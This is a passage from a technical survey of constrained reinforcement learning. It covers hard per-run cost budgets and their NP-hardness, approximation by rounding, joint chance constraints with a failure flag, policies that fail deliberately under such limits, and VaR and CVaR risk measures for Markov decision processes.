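| TRPO, no constraint | 18.2 | 19.4 | 16.2 | 55.1 |
| Lagrange multiplier | 6.4 | 14.9 | 19.2 | 55.1 |
| CPO | 10.0 | 13.2 | 17.9 | 58.0 |
| CVaR limit | 7.8 | 17.4 | 0.9 | 33.0 |
| Sauté | 4.5 | 9.1 | 0.2 | 0 |

The multiplier method and CPO keep the mean within the budget, but many runs exceed it. Sauté performs slightly worse than the multiplier method, scoring 2.77 against 2.96 on the mobile-robot task. The comparison on the arm task is less reliable because the Lagrangian algorithms did not converge there.

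On the mobile-robot task, Sauté does not achieve safety with probability one. Sootla and colleagues report that a few runs exceeded the budget. The 99th percentile of cost is zero, so at most about 1% of runs have any cost. The mean is 0.19, so those runs have an average cost of about 19 or more, which is close to the whole budget.

In another experiment, the agent could not see its remaining budget. On a double pendulum, it became overcautious, left much of the budget unused and did worse at the task. On a single pendulum, performance dropped only slightly, because all runs started from nearly the same position. The remaining budget at a given step was therefore similar across runs, and the agent hardly needed to track it.

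Raising $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with unusually high costs, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 increased it again, which the paper attributes to numerical problems. A designer therefore cannot approximate the theory's infinite penalty just by making $n$ very large. The budget is easier to change, since agents trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 could work with budgets of 40 or 80 without retraining.

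### Listing the safe states and totals

In a finite problem, McMahan and Zhu can enforce a budget exactly without a penalty. They start from the pair $(s_0,0)$, which holds the starting state and a running total cost of zero. At a pair $(s,m)$, the agent may take an action only if $m+c\le B$ for every cost $c$ the action can have. The algorithm adds every pair that the permitted actions can lead to, and repeats this for each step. The result is an ordinary MDP, which backward induction can solve.

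The algorithm has to build the list forwards from the start. If it worked backwards from the last step, it could not determine which running totals can occur and would have to allow for all real numbers.

Checking the budget one step at a time does not exclude dead ends. A car may have enough fuel to reach a remote village but not enough to leave it. Backward induction assigns a value of $-\infty$ to being in the village with that little fuel, so the agent avoids every action that might lead there. With Castellano and colleagues' minimal budgets, the agent would rule out the road to the village in advance. There are no dead ends if every state has an action that uses none of the budget.

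The amount of work depends on the cost diversity $D$, the largest number of different running totals that can occur at any one step. If each action has at most $n$ possible costs, planning takes on the order of

$$H\,|S|^2\,|A|\,n\,D$$

operations, and storing the policy takes $H|S|D$ entries. The number of samples for learning is also proportional to $D$, because the learning algorithm does not pool data between totals.

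For whole-number costs without refunds, $D$ is at most $B+1$. More generally, if each cost fits in $k$ bits, $D$ is at most $H2^{k+1}$ for one budget, and each further budget multiplies this bound by the same factor. McMahan and Zhu point out that real computers use a fixed number of bits, so the running time is technically polynomial. But with 32-bit costs $2^{k+1}$ is more than 8 billion, and they acknowledge that the method can require a prohibitive amount of computation when $k$ is large.

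### Packing a knapsack

Some dependence on the size of the numbers is unavoidable unless P = NP, because planning under a budget includes the knapsack problem as a special case. Given items with values and weights, the knapsack problem is to find the most valuable selection whose total weight is at most $B$. In McMahan and Zhu's reduction, there is one state, and at step $i$ the agent decides whether to pack item $i$. Packing it earns a reward equal to its value and uses an amount of the budget $B$ equal to its weight. Each deterministic policy corresponds to a selection, and randomising cannot help, so an algorithm that finds the best policy would also solve the knapsack problem.

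With an expected-cost limit, the same problem is easy, because the agent only has to sort the items by value per unit of weight. Suppose the budget is 10 and there are three items, one with weight 6 and value 7 and two with weight 5 and value 5. The best selection that fits the budget is the two lighter items, with a total value of 10. If only the expected weight has to stay within the budget, the agent can always pack the heavy item and add one of the others with probability 0.8, for an expected value of 11. This policy exceeds the budget in 80% of runs.

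Finding any policy that meets two budgets is already NP-hard. McMahan and Zhu show this with the partition problem, which is to divide a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. At each step, the agent assigns the next number to one of two budgets, each equal to half the total. It can stay within both only if an equal division exists. An algorithm that found any policy within both budgets, even one with very low reward, would therefore solve the partition problem, so even a loose approximation of the optimal reward is NP-hard to find.

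This hardness comes from large numbers, as with the subset-sum problem. If the costs are small whole numbers and the number of budgets is fixed, listing the pairs takes polynomial time.

### Rounding the costs

McMahan and Zhu's approximation rounds costs down to a grid, as Carpin and colleagues do, so the true total can exceed the budget $B$ by at most $\varepsilon$. Any policy that never exceeds $B$ still meets the constraint after rounding, so the resulting policy earns at least as much as the best of these. A relative version allows totals up to $B(1+\varepsilon)$. Without refunds, it needs only about $H/\varepsilon$ different totals, or 1,000 for 100 steps and a 10% error.

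If the budget must never be exceeded, one can run the same algorithm with a budget of $B-\varepsilon$. This guarantees only the optimal reward for the smaller budget, which may be far lower because the optimal reward can jump as the budget changes. The method also requires the largest cost to be moderate, either in absolute terms or relative to the budget. If large costs and large refunds can offset each other, it is NP-hard even to find a policy that has the optimal reward and only slightly exceeds the budget.

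McMahan and Zhu tested the algorithms on knapsack problems with random values and weights between 0 and 1. The exact method took about a minute for 15 steps, while the method with rounding took about 2 seconds for 100 steps. They report a rounding error of 10% in the main text, but also mention 1% in the appendix.

The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of rounding. With 15 steps there can be $2^{15}=32{,}768$ different totals, and the paper attributes the minute-long run to a running time proportional to the square of this number. But the paper's own bound is proportional to the number itself, which gives only about a million operations. In the 100-step test, no selection can exceed the budget of 100, so the test measures speed but not policy quality.

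A separate test with budgets of 0.1 and 10 is a better measure of solution quality. The optimal reward lies between the reward of the version that never exceeds the budget and that of the version that may slightly exceed it. With up to 50 steps, these two rewards were close even in the worst of ten trials, so both must have been close to the optimum. This is good evidence for random problems, but those are often easier than the worst case.

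### Rounding the rewards instead

*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives an approximation that never exceeds the budget and comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal reward. It swaps the roles of reward and cost. For each state $s$ and each required expected reward $v$, the algorithm finds the lowest cost at which the agent can achieve $v$. It then picks the largest $v$ whose cost is within the budget. In the example with three items, a value of 10 requires a weight of 10 and a value of 11 requires a weight of 11, so the best value for a budget of 10 is 10. Rounding now affects the rewards but not the costs.

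When the next state is random, the agent has to decide how much reward to demand in each possible case. It chooses an action and a demand $v_{s'}$ for each next state such that

$$r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v_{s'}\ \ge\ v.$$

Suppose the agent demands an expected reward of $v=5$, its action earns 1, and two next states are equally likely. It can then demand 4 in both states, or 6 in one and 2 in the other. If the budget must hold in every run, the cost of a choice is the immediate cost plus the larger of the two future costs, so it makes sense to demand more in the state where reward can be earned at lower cost. The agent remembers its current demand instead of its running total.

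The number of possible combinations of demands grows exponentially with the number of next states. McMahan's algorithm chooses the demands one state at a time and rounds the partial sum after each choice, as in standard approximations for the knapsack problem. The running time is of order

$$\frac{H^7|S|^5|A|\,r_{\max}^3}{\varepsilon^3},$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. This is polynomial if the rewards are not too large. However, with 50 steps, 100 states, 4 actions, rewards of at most 1 and $\varepsilon=0.5$, it comes to more than $10^{23}$ operations. McMahan also describes a faster variant, but for now the result matters mainly for the theory.

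McMahan's algorithm does not contradict the earlier paper, which describes its own guarantee as the best possible in the worst case. That description relies on the hardness of finding any policy within two budgets. With one budget, only the exact optimum is hard to find. Backward induction easily finds the policy with the lowest worst-case cost, and if that policy exceeds the budget, every policy does. McMahan's algorithm handles one budget at a time, since a version for two would solve the partition problem. It does not cover budgets that only have to hold with high probability.

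| | Exact optimum | Budget always met, reward nearly optimal | Reward at least optimal, budget exceeded by at most $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected costs, any number of limits | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| One budget in every run | NP-hard | Polynomial, if rewards are not too large | Polynomial, if costs are not too large |
| Two or more budgets in every run | NP-hard | NP-hard | Polynomial for a fixed number of budgets, if costs are not too large |

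The same algorithm finds nearly optimal deterministic policies when the limit is on expected cost. Whether this was possible in polynomial time had been an open question for nearly 25 years.

### Staying within the budget while learning

The guarantees so far concern the policy the agent uses after training. Sootla and colleagues list violations during training as a limitation of their method, and McMahan and Zhu call learning without violations an important open question. Castellano and colleagues assume that the agent can sample any state-action pair from a simulator, where damage has no real consequences. Without a simulator or prior knowledge, an agent can find out whether an action causes damage only by trying it. If the budget is zero, a single trial that causes damage violates the constraint.

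## Limits on the probability of failure

Few physical systems can be safe in every run. A strong enough gust can push a drone into a wall whatever the controller does, so a designer may require that a flight avoid collisions with probability 0.99 instead of 1. Engineers call such a requirement a chance constraint.

### Per-step and joint limits

Let $U$ be the set of unsafe states. A per-step chance constraint limits the probability of being in $U$ at each time separately, while a joint chance constraint limits the probability of being there at any time during the run:

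$$\text{per-step: } \Pr(S_t\in U)\le\delta_t\ \text{ for every } t,\qquad \text{joint: } \Pr(S_t\in U\text{ for some }t)\le\delta.$$

Wang and Gros (2022) point out in *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* that "joint" can also refer to several constraints at a single time step. They call the limit for the whole run "mission-wide".

The per-step probability is a sum of entries in the time-indexed occupancy measure, $\sum_{s\in U}\sum_a d_t(s,a)$, so a linear program can include per-step limits directly. Adding these sums over time gives the expected number of unsafe steps, $\mathbb{E}[N]$. The joint constraint concerns $\Pr(N\ge1)$ instead, and

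$$\Pr(N\ge1)=\mathbb{E}[N]-\sum_{k\ge2}\Pr(N\ge k).$$

The occupancy measure determines $\mathbb{E}[N]$, in which a run that fails twice counts twice, but not the terms after the minus sign. This is why policies A, B and C have the same average number of risky steps but different chances of taking any risk.

Limiting the probability of failure at each step guarantees little about whole runs. If each of 100 steps is unsafe with probability 1%, the chance of at least one unsafe step can be as low as 1% (if the same runs are unsafe at every step) or as high as 100% (if every run has exactly one unsafe step). It is 63% if failures are independent. The sum of the per-step probabilities is always an upper bound on this chance (the union bound), and designers often limit the sum instead.

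Counting unsafe steps can even rank policies in the wrong order. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) compares two policies over three steps. One becomes unsafe at the first step with probability 0.1 and stays unsafe, and the other becomes unsafe at the last step with probability 0.2. The first is safer but averages 0.3 unsafe steps, against 0.2 for the second. If the two are otherwise equally good, the second scores better under a penalty for each unsafe step, however large the penalty is.

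### The failure flag

Double counting is impossible if a failure ends the run, as a crash does. A run can then enter $U$ only once, so the probability of failure equals the expected number of entries. For a run that starts in a safe state, this is

$$\Pr(\text{failure})=\sum_t\sum_{s\notin U}\sum_a d_t(s,a)\sum_{s'\in U}P(s'\mid s,a),$$

which is linear in the occupancy measure.

If the run continues after a failure, one bit of memory has the same effect. Schmid and colleagues add a flag $b_t$ that is 1 as long as every state so far has been safe and 0 from the first failure onwards:

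$$b_0=\mathbf 1\{S_0\notin U\},\qquad b_{t+1}=b_t\,\mathbf 1\{S_{t+1}\notin U\}.$$

The probability that a run of $H$ steps is safe is now $\mathbb{E}[b_H]$, which is linear in the occupancy measure of the enlarged MDP. The flag only doubles the number of states.

In this literature the agent usually minimises an operating cost, such as fuel, instead of maximising a reward. Schmid and colleagues look for the policy with the lowest expected cost among those with $\mathbb{E}[b_H]\ge\alpha$. They attach a multiplier $\lambda$ to the safety probability and, for each value of $\lambda$, solve an ordinary MDP by working backwards from the last step:

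$$J_H(s,b)=\ell_H(s)-\lambda b,\qquad J_t(s,b)=\min_a\Big\{\ell_t(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[J_{t+1}(S_{t+1},b_{t+1})\big]\Big\}.$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the cost of a step, and $\lambda$ acts as a bonus for finishing safely. Increasing $\lambda$ never lowers the safety or the cost of the resulting policy, so the algorithm can find the right value by bisection, starting from the interval $[0, (\bar C-\underline C)/(\bar V-\alpha)]$. Here $\bar C$ and $\bar V$ are the cost and safety of the safest policy, and $\underline C$ is the lowest possible cost. This requires $\bar V>\alpha$, the Slater condition for this problem.

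### Why the best policy may toss a coin

*Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* gives a three-state example of what happens at the right multiplier. The agent chooses once between giving up, which has a cost of 0 and leads to an unsafe state, and trying, which has a cost of 1 and leads to a safe or an unsafe state with probability 1/2 each. The run must be safe with probability at least 0.25.

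| Policy | Probability of safety | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Give up | 0 | 0 |
| Try | 0.5 | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin to decide | 0.25 | 0.5 |

With the bonus included, giving up has a cost of 0 and trying has a cost of $1-\lambda/2$. The agent gives up if $\lambda<2$ and tries if $\lambda>2$. At $\lambda=2$ the two are equally good, and only a coin toss between them meets the limit at the lowest cost.

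Schmid and colleagues prove that it is always enough to choose at random between two deterministic policies that use only the state, the time and the flag. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its safety and cost. Choosing between two policies at random can give any point on the line segment between them, so the achievable points form a convex region. The lowest-cost point with safety $\alpha$ lies on the region's lower edge, either at a deterministic policy or on a line segment between two of them.

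The halving procedure ends with one policy whose safety $V_1$ is slightly below the required level $\alpha$ and one whose safety $V_2$ is high enough. The agent picks the safer one with probability $(\alpha-V_1)/(V_2-V_1)$. After $M$ halvings, the expected cost exceeds the optimum by at most $2^{-M}/4$ times the length of the initial interval. In the three-state example this length is 4, so 20 halvings guarantee an error below one millionth.

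### Linear programs and a costlier kind of memory

Halving approaches the optimum but may not reach it. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2024) solves finite problems exactly with two linear programs. The first finds the best multiplier $\lambda^*$, but the values $J_t$ it computes may be too low in states that do not affect the optimum, so a policy based on them can choose bad actions there. The second fixes $\lambda^*$ and computes the correct values for all states. Among the policies that are optimal for $\lambda^*$, the algorithm then finds the one with the lowest cost and the safest one, and mixes them as before.

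The first of these programs is the dual of the linear program for the enlarged occupancy measure. In a finite problem, one can therefore also solve the occupancy-measure program and normalise its solution to get a policy. This policy randomises at each step rather than once at the start, with the same expected cost and safety.

The 2024 paper also covers tasks in which the agent must reach a target without entering $U$ first. The flag then needs three values: failed, still under way and successful. In a test with a simulated robot on a grid of 121 positions over 15 steps, the computation took six to ten minutes. The safest policy for staying out of the unsafe region succeeded with probability 94.7% at a cost of 11.87. Lowering the required probability to 90% reduced the cost to 3.63.

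These figures are for the grid. When the robot moved continuously, the same policy was safe in only 86.4% of simulated runs. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* proves that for smooth dynamics the error from using a grid shrinks in proportion to the width of the cells, so a designer can compensate by requiring slightly more safety on the grid. But in a space with many dimensions, refining the grid quickly produces too many cells.

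Wang and Gros take a different route and give the objective an infinite penalty if the probability of safety is too low. Dynamic programming passes expected values back from one step to the next. This works for a penalty that is linear in the probability, such as $\lambda$ times the chance of failure, but not for one that jumps. They therefore add to the state a whole function,

$$F_t(s)=\Pr(S_1,\dots,S_{t-1}\notin U,\ S_t=s),$$

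whose sum over the safe states at the last step is the probability of a safe run.

With 100 states, $F_t$ consists of 100 real numbers, whereas Schmid and colleagues use one bit. For each safe state $s$, the number is the probability of being in $s$ with the flag at 1, so it is already part of the enlarged occupancy measure. The linear program optimises over these numbers once, while Wang and Gros need a plan for every $F_t$ that could arise. The next $F_t$ also depends on the policy's action in every state, so they have to consider the actions for all states together. They demonstrate the method only on a one-dimensional problem with two steps, and they consider only deterministic policies. In the three-state example, a deterministic policy has to try every time, so its cost is twice that of the coin toss.

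### Infinite horizons

If a system runs for ever and its risk of failure at every step stays above a fixed positive level, it is certain to fail. For example, a rover that crashes with probability 0.001 per hour will crash eventually. Schmid and colleagues (2023) note that engineers therefore often use per-step limits for systems without a fixed end. Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, keep the joint limit, requiring the system to stay safe for ever with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ while minimising a discounted operating cost.

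There is no last step at which to read the flag, so they add a second bit, $\psi_t$, which is 1 only at the moment of the first failure:

$$\psi_{t+1}=b_t-b_{t+1},\qquad \Pr(\text{failure at some time})=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\psi_t\Big]\le\varepsilon.$$

The constraint is now an ordinary limit on an undiscounted expected total. If the designer discounted the risk as well, with $\gamma=0.95$, a crash at step 50 would count less than 8% as much as a crash at the start. Because operating costs are discounted and failures are not, the best balance between them shifts over time. Cordiano and colleagues therefore also add $\gamma^t$ to the state, which gives the agent the current time.

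The limit is achievable only if, under some policy, the probabilities of a first failure at each time add up to at most $\varepsilon$. This can happen even with unbounded noise. Suppose a controller drives the system towards a safe target so that the expected squared distance at time $t$ is at most $\rho^t x_0^2$, where $x_0^2$ is the initial squared distance and $\rho<1$. If every unsafe state is at a squared distance of at least $a$ from the target, then by Markov's inequality the probability of being unsafe at time $t$ is at most $\rho^t x_0^2/a$. These probabilities add up to at most $x_0^2/(a(1-\rho))$. With $\rho=1/2$ and $x_0^2=a/20$, the risk over all time is at most 10%.

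If some policy keeps the probability of failure strictly below the limit, strong duality holds, and the agent can again learn with a fixed penalty $\lambda$ for the first failure. Cordiano and colleagues train a neural network on many values of $\lambda$ and then choose the right value for the starting state.

They also conclude that their updates of $\lambda$ lead to a deterministic policy that is both optimal and within the limit. The three-state example contradicts this. Suppose both end states last forever at no cost and $\varepsilon=0.75$. Then $\lambda$ rises while the agent gives up, because the probability of failure is 1, and falls while it tries, because the probability is 0.5. The policy therefore keeps switching as $\lambda$ moves back and forth around 2. The proof assumes that the failure probabilities of successive policies converge, but here they do not. Neither deterministic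 policy is both optimal and within the limit, since giving up breaks the limit and trying costs twice as much as the coin toss.

### Failing on purpose

In the three-state example, an agent that always tries is safe in half of its runs. The optimal policy is safe in only a quarter, because it deliberately gives up in half of its runs. It can do this because the designer required no higher probability of safety and giving up carries no penalty.

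A joint chance constraint lets the agent fail with a limited probability, and the lowest-cost policy fails where failing reduces cost the most. Once a run has failed, the flag stays at 0 and the agent has no further reason to avoid unsafe states. Schmid and colleagues (2023) observed this with a simulated vehicle that had to stay out of a forbidden area with probability 0.9. After entering the area by accident, the vehicle kept driving through it if that reduced the cost. Its average cost was 7,260, compared with 7,580 for an equally safe policy that had a penalty for every unsafe step and left the area as fast as possible.

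In another of their examples, a government wants to catch as many fish as possible over 100 steps. With probability at least 0.75, the stock must never fall below 13 units, a level from which it almost never recovers. The policy with the flag catches 130.1 units on average, compared with 121.7 for the policy with a penalty for every unsafe step. However, once the stock is in serious danger, the policy with the flag catches all the remaining fish. The policy with repeated penalties also fishes out the stock, but only near the end, when few steps remain to be penalized.

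The 2024 paper calls such behaviour "hedonistic". Whether it is a defect depends on the application. If an office may exceed its temperature limit on a few days, it makes sense to choose the days when cooling is most expensive, since this saves money and the discomfort is temporary. But if an aircraft crashes, the fuel it no longer uses is not a real saving for the airline.

One remedy is to penalize failure. In the three-state example, the agent tries every time if the penalty for each failed run is above 2, and gives up as often as the limit allows if it is below 2. A penalty above 2 makes the limit redundant, because an agent that always tries is safe in half of its runs. But the designer would then have to know the right penalty, which a limit on probability was supposed to make unnecessary.

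*Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* illustrates the problem using a delivery robot that must reach its target with probability at least 0.6 while using as little energy as possible. Under the standard formulation, the robot sometimes gives up and otherwise takes a long, safe route. The paper's alternative ignores the energy used in failed runs, so the robot takes riskier shortcuts. Over 1,000 simulations, its successful deliveries used an average energy of 19.7, compared with 21.8 under the standard formulation.

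The paper also compares the two formulations on four obstacle courses, again with a required success probability of 0.6. The table gives average costs.

| Course | Failed runs: standard | Failed runs: alternative | Successful runs: standard | Successful runs: alternative | All runs: standard | All runs: alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.96 | 6.85 | 16.38 | 16.23 | 9.84 | 12.53 |
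| Wall with a slit | 0.68 | 6.75 | 16.23 | 14.31 | 9.46 | 11.39 |
| Zigzag | 0.72 | 6.83 | 13.30 | 12.63 | 8.47 | 10.16 |
| Balls | 0.73 | 4.10 | 9.21 | 7.04 | 5.85 | 5.93 |

Under the standard formulation, failed runs cost less than 1 because the robot hardly moves. On the course with the slit, lowering the required success probability increased the number of runs in which the robot gave up, much as a different coin would in the three-state example, but did not reduce the cost of successful runs. Under the alternative formulation, the cost of a successful run fell from 17.0 to 12.4 as the success rate fell from 96% to 46%, because the robot went through the slit instead of around the wall.

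### Leaving runs out of the average

The obvious way to ignore failed runs is to count the cost of successful runs only. But this gives the agent a reason to sabotage an expensive run, since a failure would remove its cost from the total. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* therefore lets the optimiser choose a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 for every run and solves

$$\min_{\pi,\,w}\ \mathbb{E}[\,w\,C\,]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\,w\,\mathbf 1\{\text{success}\}\big]\ge\alpha,$$

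where $C$ is now the operating cost of the run. Failed runs with a positive cost get weight 0, because they add to the cost without helping to meet the requirement. Expensive successful runs can get weight 0 too, so the agent gains nothing by making them fail. For a fixed multiplier $\lambda$, a run counts if it succeeds and costs less than $\lambda$.

In effect, the agent minimises the average cost of its lowest-cost successful runs, counting just enough of them to reach a total probability of $\alpha$. All other runs do not affect the objective, whether they succeed or fail and whatever their cost. On the simple course, using this objective raised the average cost over all runs by 27% and lowered the average cost of successful runs by only 1%.

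Policies with very different levels of safety can therefore have the same objective value. In the three-state example, every successful run has a cost of 1. An agent that always tries succeeds with probability 0.5 and can count half of its successes, while an agent that tries half the time succeeds with probability 0.25 and counts all of them. Both have an objective value of 0.25, so the new formulation permits deliberate failure here without rewarding it.

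The paper suggests a second optimisation to select the safest of the optimal policies. But this maximises the weighted probability of success, which is 0.25 for both agents, so it could select either. Maximising the unweighted probability instead, while keeping the weighted cost and success at their optimal values, would select the agent that always tries. The researchers found no measurable ambiguity of this kind in their longer problems, where almost any state offers some chance of a low-cost success.

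The alternative formulation also needs more memory, because whether a run counts depends on its total cost. The experiments used a grid of 225 values for the running cost, which raised the number of states from 2,500 to 562,500. Solving the problem for one value of $\lambda$ took 80 to 110 seconds. A reinforcement learning algorithm without a grid took between one and a half and just over two hours. It found lower-cost successful deliveries than the grid method on only one of the four courses.

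### Staying within a budget with a given probability

Suppose now that failure means exceeding a budget $B$, so that the requirement is

$$\Pr(C\le B)\ge\tau.$$

With $\tau=1$, this is a budget that must hold in every run. With a smaller $\tau$, the agent still has to remember its running total, because a flag that changes when the budget runs out does not show how much is left. *The Odds of Staying on Budget* (Haase and Kiefer, 2014) studies how hard it is to decide whether there is a policy that meets such a requirement.

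The choice with the lowest expected cost can still exceed a limit on the probability of failure. Suppose walking to an appointment always takes 30 minutes, while the bus takes 10 minutes with probability 0.8 and 60 minutes otherwise. The bus is faster on average, at 20 minutes, but only walking gets a traveller there within 30 minutes with probability at least 0.9.

Haase and Kiefer assume that costs are non-negative whole numbers and that every run eventually reaches a final state. They distinguish acyclic models, in which a run can never return to an earlier state, from models with cycles. They also treat Markov chains, where there are no choices and the task is only to check the probability.

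| | No choices (Markov chain) | With choices (MDP) |
|---|---|---|
| Acyclic | PP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| General | In PSPACE, and probably harder than the acyclic case | EXP-complete |

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and EXP is the class it can solve in exponential time. The complete problems are the hardest in each class. An EXP-complete problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP. PP contains the problems that come down to whether a randomised polynomial-time computation answers "yes" with probability at least 1/2. It includes all of NP. (These results allow combinations of upper and lower limits on the total cost, but checking an acyclic chain is PP-hard even with a single budget.)

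It may seem surprising that merely checking a probability is so hard. Suppose a run has $n$ steps, and at step $i$ a fair coin decides whether the cost is $w_i$ or 0. The total is then the sum of a random subset of the numbers $w_1,\dots,w_n$, and

$$\Pr(C\le B)=\frac{\text{number of subsets with a sum of at most }B}{2^n}.$$

Comparing this probability with $\tau$ requires knowing whether there are enough such subsets, whereas a typical NP problem only requires deciding whether at least one subset of a certain kind exists.

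The difficulty comes from large numbers, as it does with budgets that must hold in every run. Complexity theory measures running time against the length of the input, in which numbers are written in binary. A budget of a trillion takes 40 binary digits, but the agent may need about a trillion memory values to track how much of the budget it has used. Each additional digit doubles the number of memory values.

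If costs are small whole numbers, the problem is tractable, because the agent needs at most $B+2$ memory values to track the running total. Finding the highest probability of staying within the budget is then an ordinary MDP problem, and some deterministic policy based on the state and the running total is optimal. With 30 coin tosses and costs of at most 100, there are more than a billion subsets but at most 3,001 different totals, and a short program can calculate the probability of each. If the agent also has to maximise a reward subject to the limit, the linear program for the enlarged occupancy measure still applies, but the best policy may have to randomise.

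Hardness also matters less in practice when someone only needs to check a given policy. About 18,000 independent simulated runs are enough to estimate any probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, whatever the size of the costs. An exact answer is then needed only if the true probability is very close to $\tau$. Simulation does not find a good policy, but one can do so by rounding costs down to a grid, as McMahan and Zhu do. The resulting policy is at least as likely to stay within a slightly larger budget as the best policy is to stay within $B$.

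A funding body might instead ask for the smallest budget that suffices with probability $\tau$. Haase and Kiefer show that for a Markov chain, finding this budget is essentially as hard as checking one given budget. They derive an upper bound on the answer and use binary search, which needs about 40 checks to find the right value among a trillion.

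## Limits on the worst outcomes: value at risk, CVaR and variance

In finance, the smallest budget that suffices with a given probability goes by the name of value at risk (VaR). For a total cost $C$ and a level $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C)=\min\{\eta:\Pr(C\le\eta)\ge\alpha\}.$$

The limit $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C)\le b$ is the same requirement as $\Pr(C\le b)\ge\alpha$, so everything said about staying within a budget with a given probability also applies here. Neither form limits how far the remaining runs can go over budget. If 5% of a robot's runs go over budget, the VaR at the 95% level is the same whether those runs go over by a little or destroy the robot.

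Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of those worst runs:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\frac1{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1\mathrm{VaR}_u(C)\,du.$$

It is never below the VaR, so a limit on CVaR also limits VaR. Banking regulators have adopted it as a standard, as Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) note in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*. Algorithms mostly use an equivalent formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev:

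$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_\eta\Big\{\eta+\frac{\mathbb{E}[(C-\eta)^+]}{1-\alpha}\Big\},\qquad x^+=\max(x,0).$$

Raising $\eta$ increases the first term at rate 1 and lowers the second at rate $\Pr(C>\eta)/(1-\alpha)$. Their sum therefore falls as long as more than a fraction $1-\alpha$ of runs have a cost above $\eta$, which is true until $\eta$ reaches the VaR.

For policies A (repeat), B (toss again) and C (do the opposite), with $\alpha=1/2$, the expression in braces takes the following values.

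| | $\eta=0$ | $\eta=1$ | $\eta=2$ | CVaR (smallest value) | VaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

With $\eta=0$ the expression depends only on the expected cost, so it is the same for all three. With $\eta=1$ it is $1+2q$, where $q$ is again the probability of two risky steps. Like CVaR, the VaR of the total cost is not a function of the occupancy measure. A has the lowest VaR, because half of its runs have zero cost, but the highest CVaR.

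### The cost of a step and the cost of a run

Some researchers apply CVaR to the cost of a single step instead. If we pick a step at random from a long run, it has the state-action pair $(s,a)$ with probability $d(s,a)$, so the CVaR of its cost is

$$\min_\eta\Big\{\eta+\frac1{1-\alpha}\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,(c(s,a)-\eta)^+\Big\}.$$

The CVaR of the cost at a random step is a function of the occupancy measure. It equals 1 for A, B and C, since each step costs 0 or 1 with equal probability under all three. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) states that this criterion differs from the CVaR of cumulative cost and does not distinguish isolated bad periods from clusters of them. The criterion suits harm that does not accumulate, such as hourly noise from a machine. For a budget on total cost, it gives only an upper bound, since the CVaR of the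 total over $H$ steps is at most $H$ times the CVaR of a random step. In the example this bound is 2, and only A reaches it.

The step version of CVaR can also be hard to minimise, which is what a safety designer wants to do. Its formula is a minimum of linear functions of $d$, so it is concave, and an algorithm minimising a concave function can get stuck in a local optimum. Wang and colleagues accordingly prove only that their method converges to a locally optimal policy, and only if it comes close enough to that policy sufficiently late in training. Maximising a concave function over a polytope is easy, and *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (Xia, Yu and Glynn, 2023) does this for CVaR with two linear programs. The decision-maker in that paper is a risk-seeker who wants the best periods to be as good as possible, and the best policy may have to randomise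 between two actions.

*Measurized Markov Decision Processes* (Adelman and Olivares-Nadal, 2024) treats the whole distribution over states as the state of a larger, deterministic process. A designer can then limit the variance or the CVaR in each period separately. These limits depend only on the time-indexed occupancy measure, so they still don't distinguish between A, B and C.

### Carrying the running cost

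To control the CVaR of the total, the agent can again carry its running cost. For a fixed $\eta$, $\mathbb{E}[(C-\eta)^+]$ is then linear in the enlarged occupancy measure. If $\theta(m)$ is the probability that the total is $m$, the problem is

$$\min_\eta\ \min_{\tilde d}\ \Big\{\eta+\frac1{1-\alpha}\sum_m\theta(m)\,(m-\eta)^+\Big\},$$

where the flow equations restrict $\tilde d$, and $\theta$ is linear in $\tilde d$. The variables $\eta$ and $\theta$ multiply each other, and Carpin and colleagues know of no efficient method that finds the global minimum over both at once. They fix $\eta$, solve the linear program, and repeat this for other values of $\eta$. If costs are whole numbers, it is enough to try whole numbers, because the VaR is always one of the best choices. Otherwise a grid of spacing $\Delta$ adds an error of at most $\Delta$.

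The same scan works when the agent maximises reward under a CVaR constraint, the problem that *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses. Suppose each risky action in the two-step example earns 1 and the CVaR at the 50% level must not exceed 1.5. With $\eta=0$, the constraint limits the expected cost to 0.75, so the agent earns 0.75. With $\eta=1$, the constraint becomes $1+2q\le1.5$, so the agent can take one risk for certain and a second with probability $q=1/4$, which earns 1.25. With $\eta=2$, no policy satisfies the constraint. The best reward is therefore 1.25.

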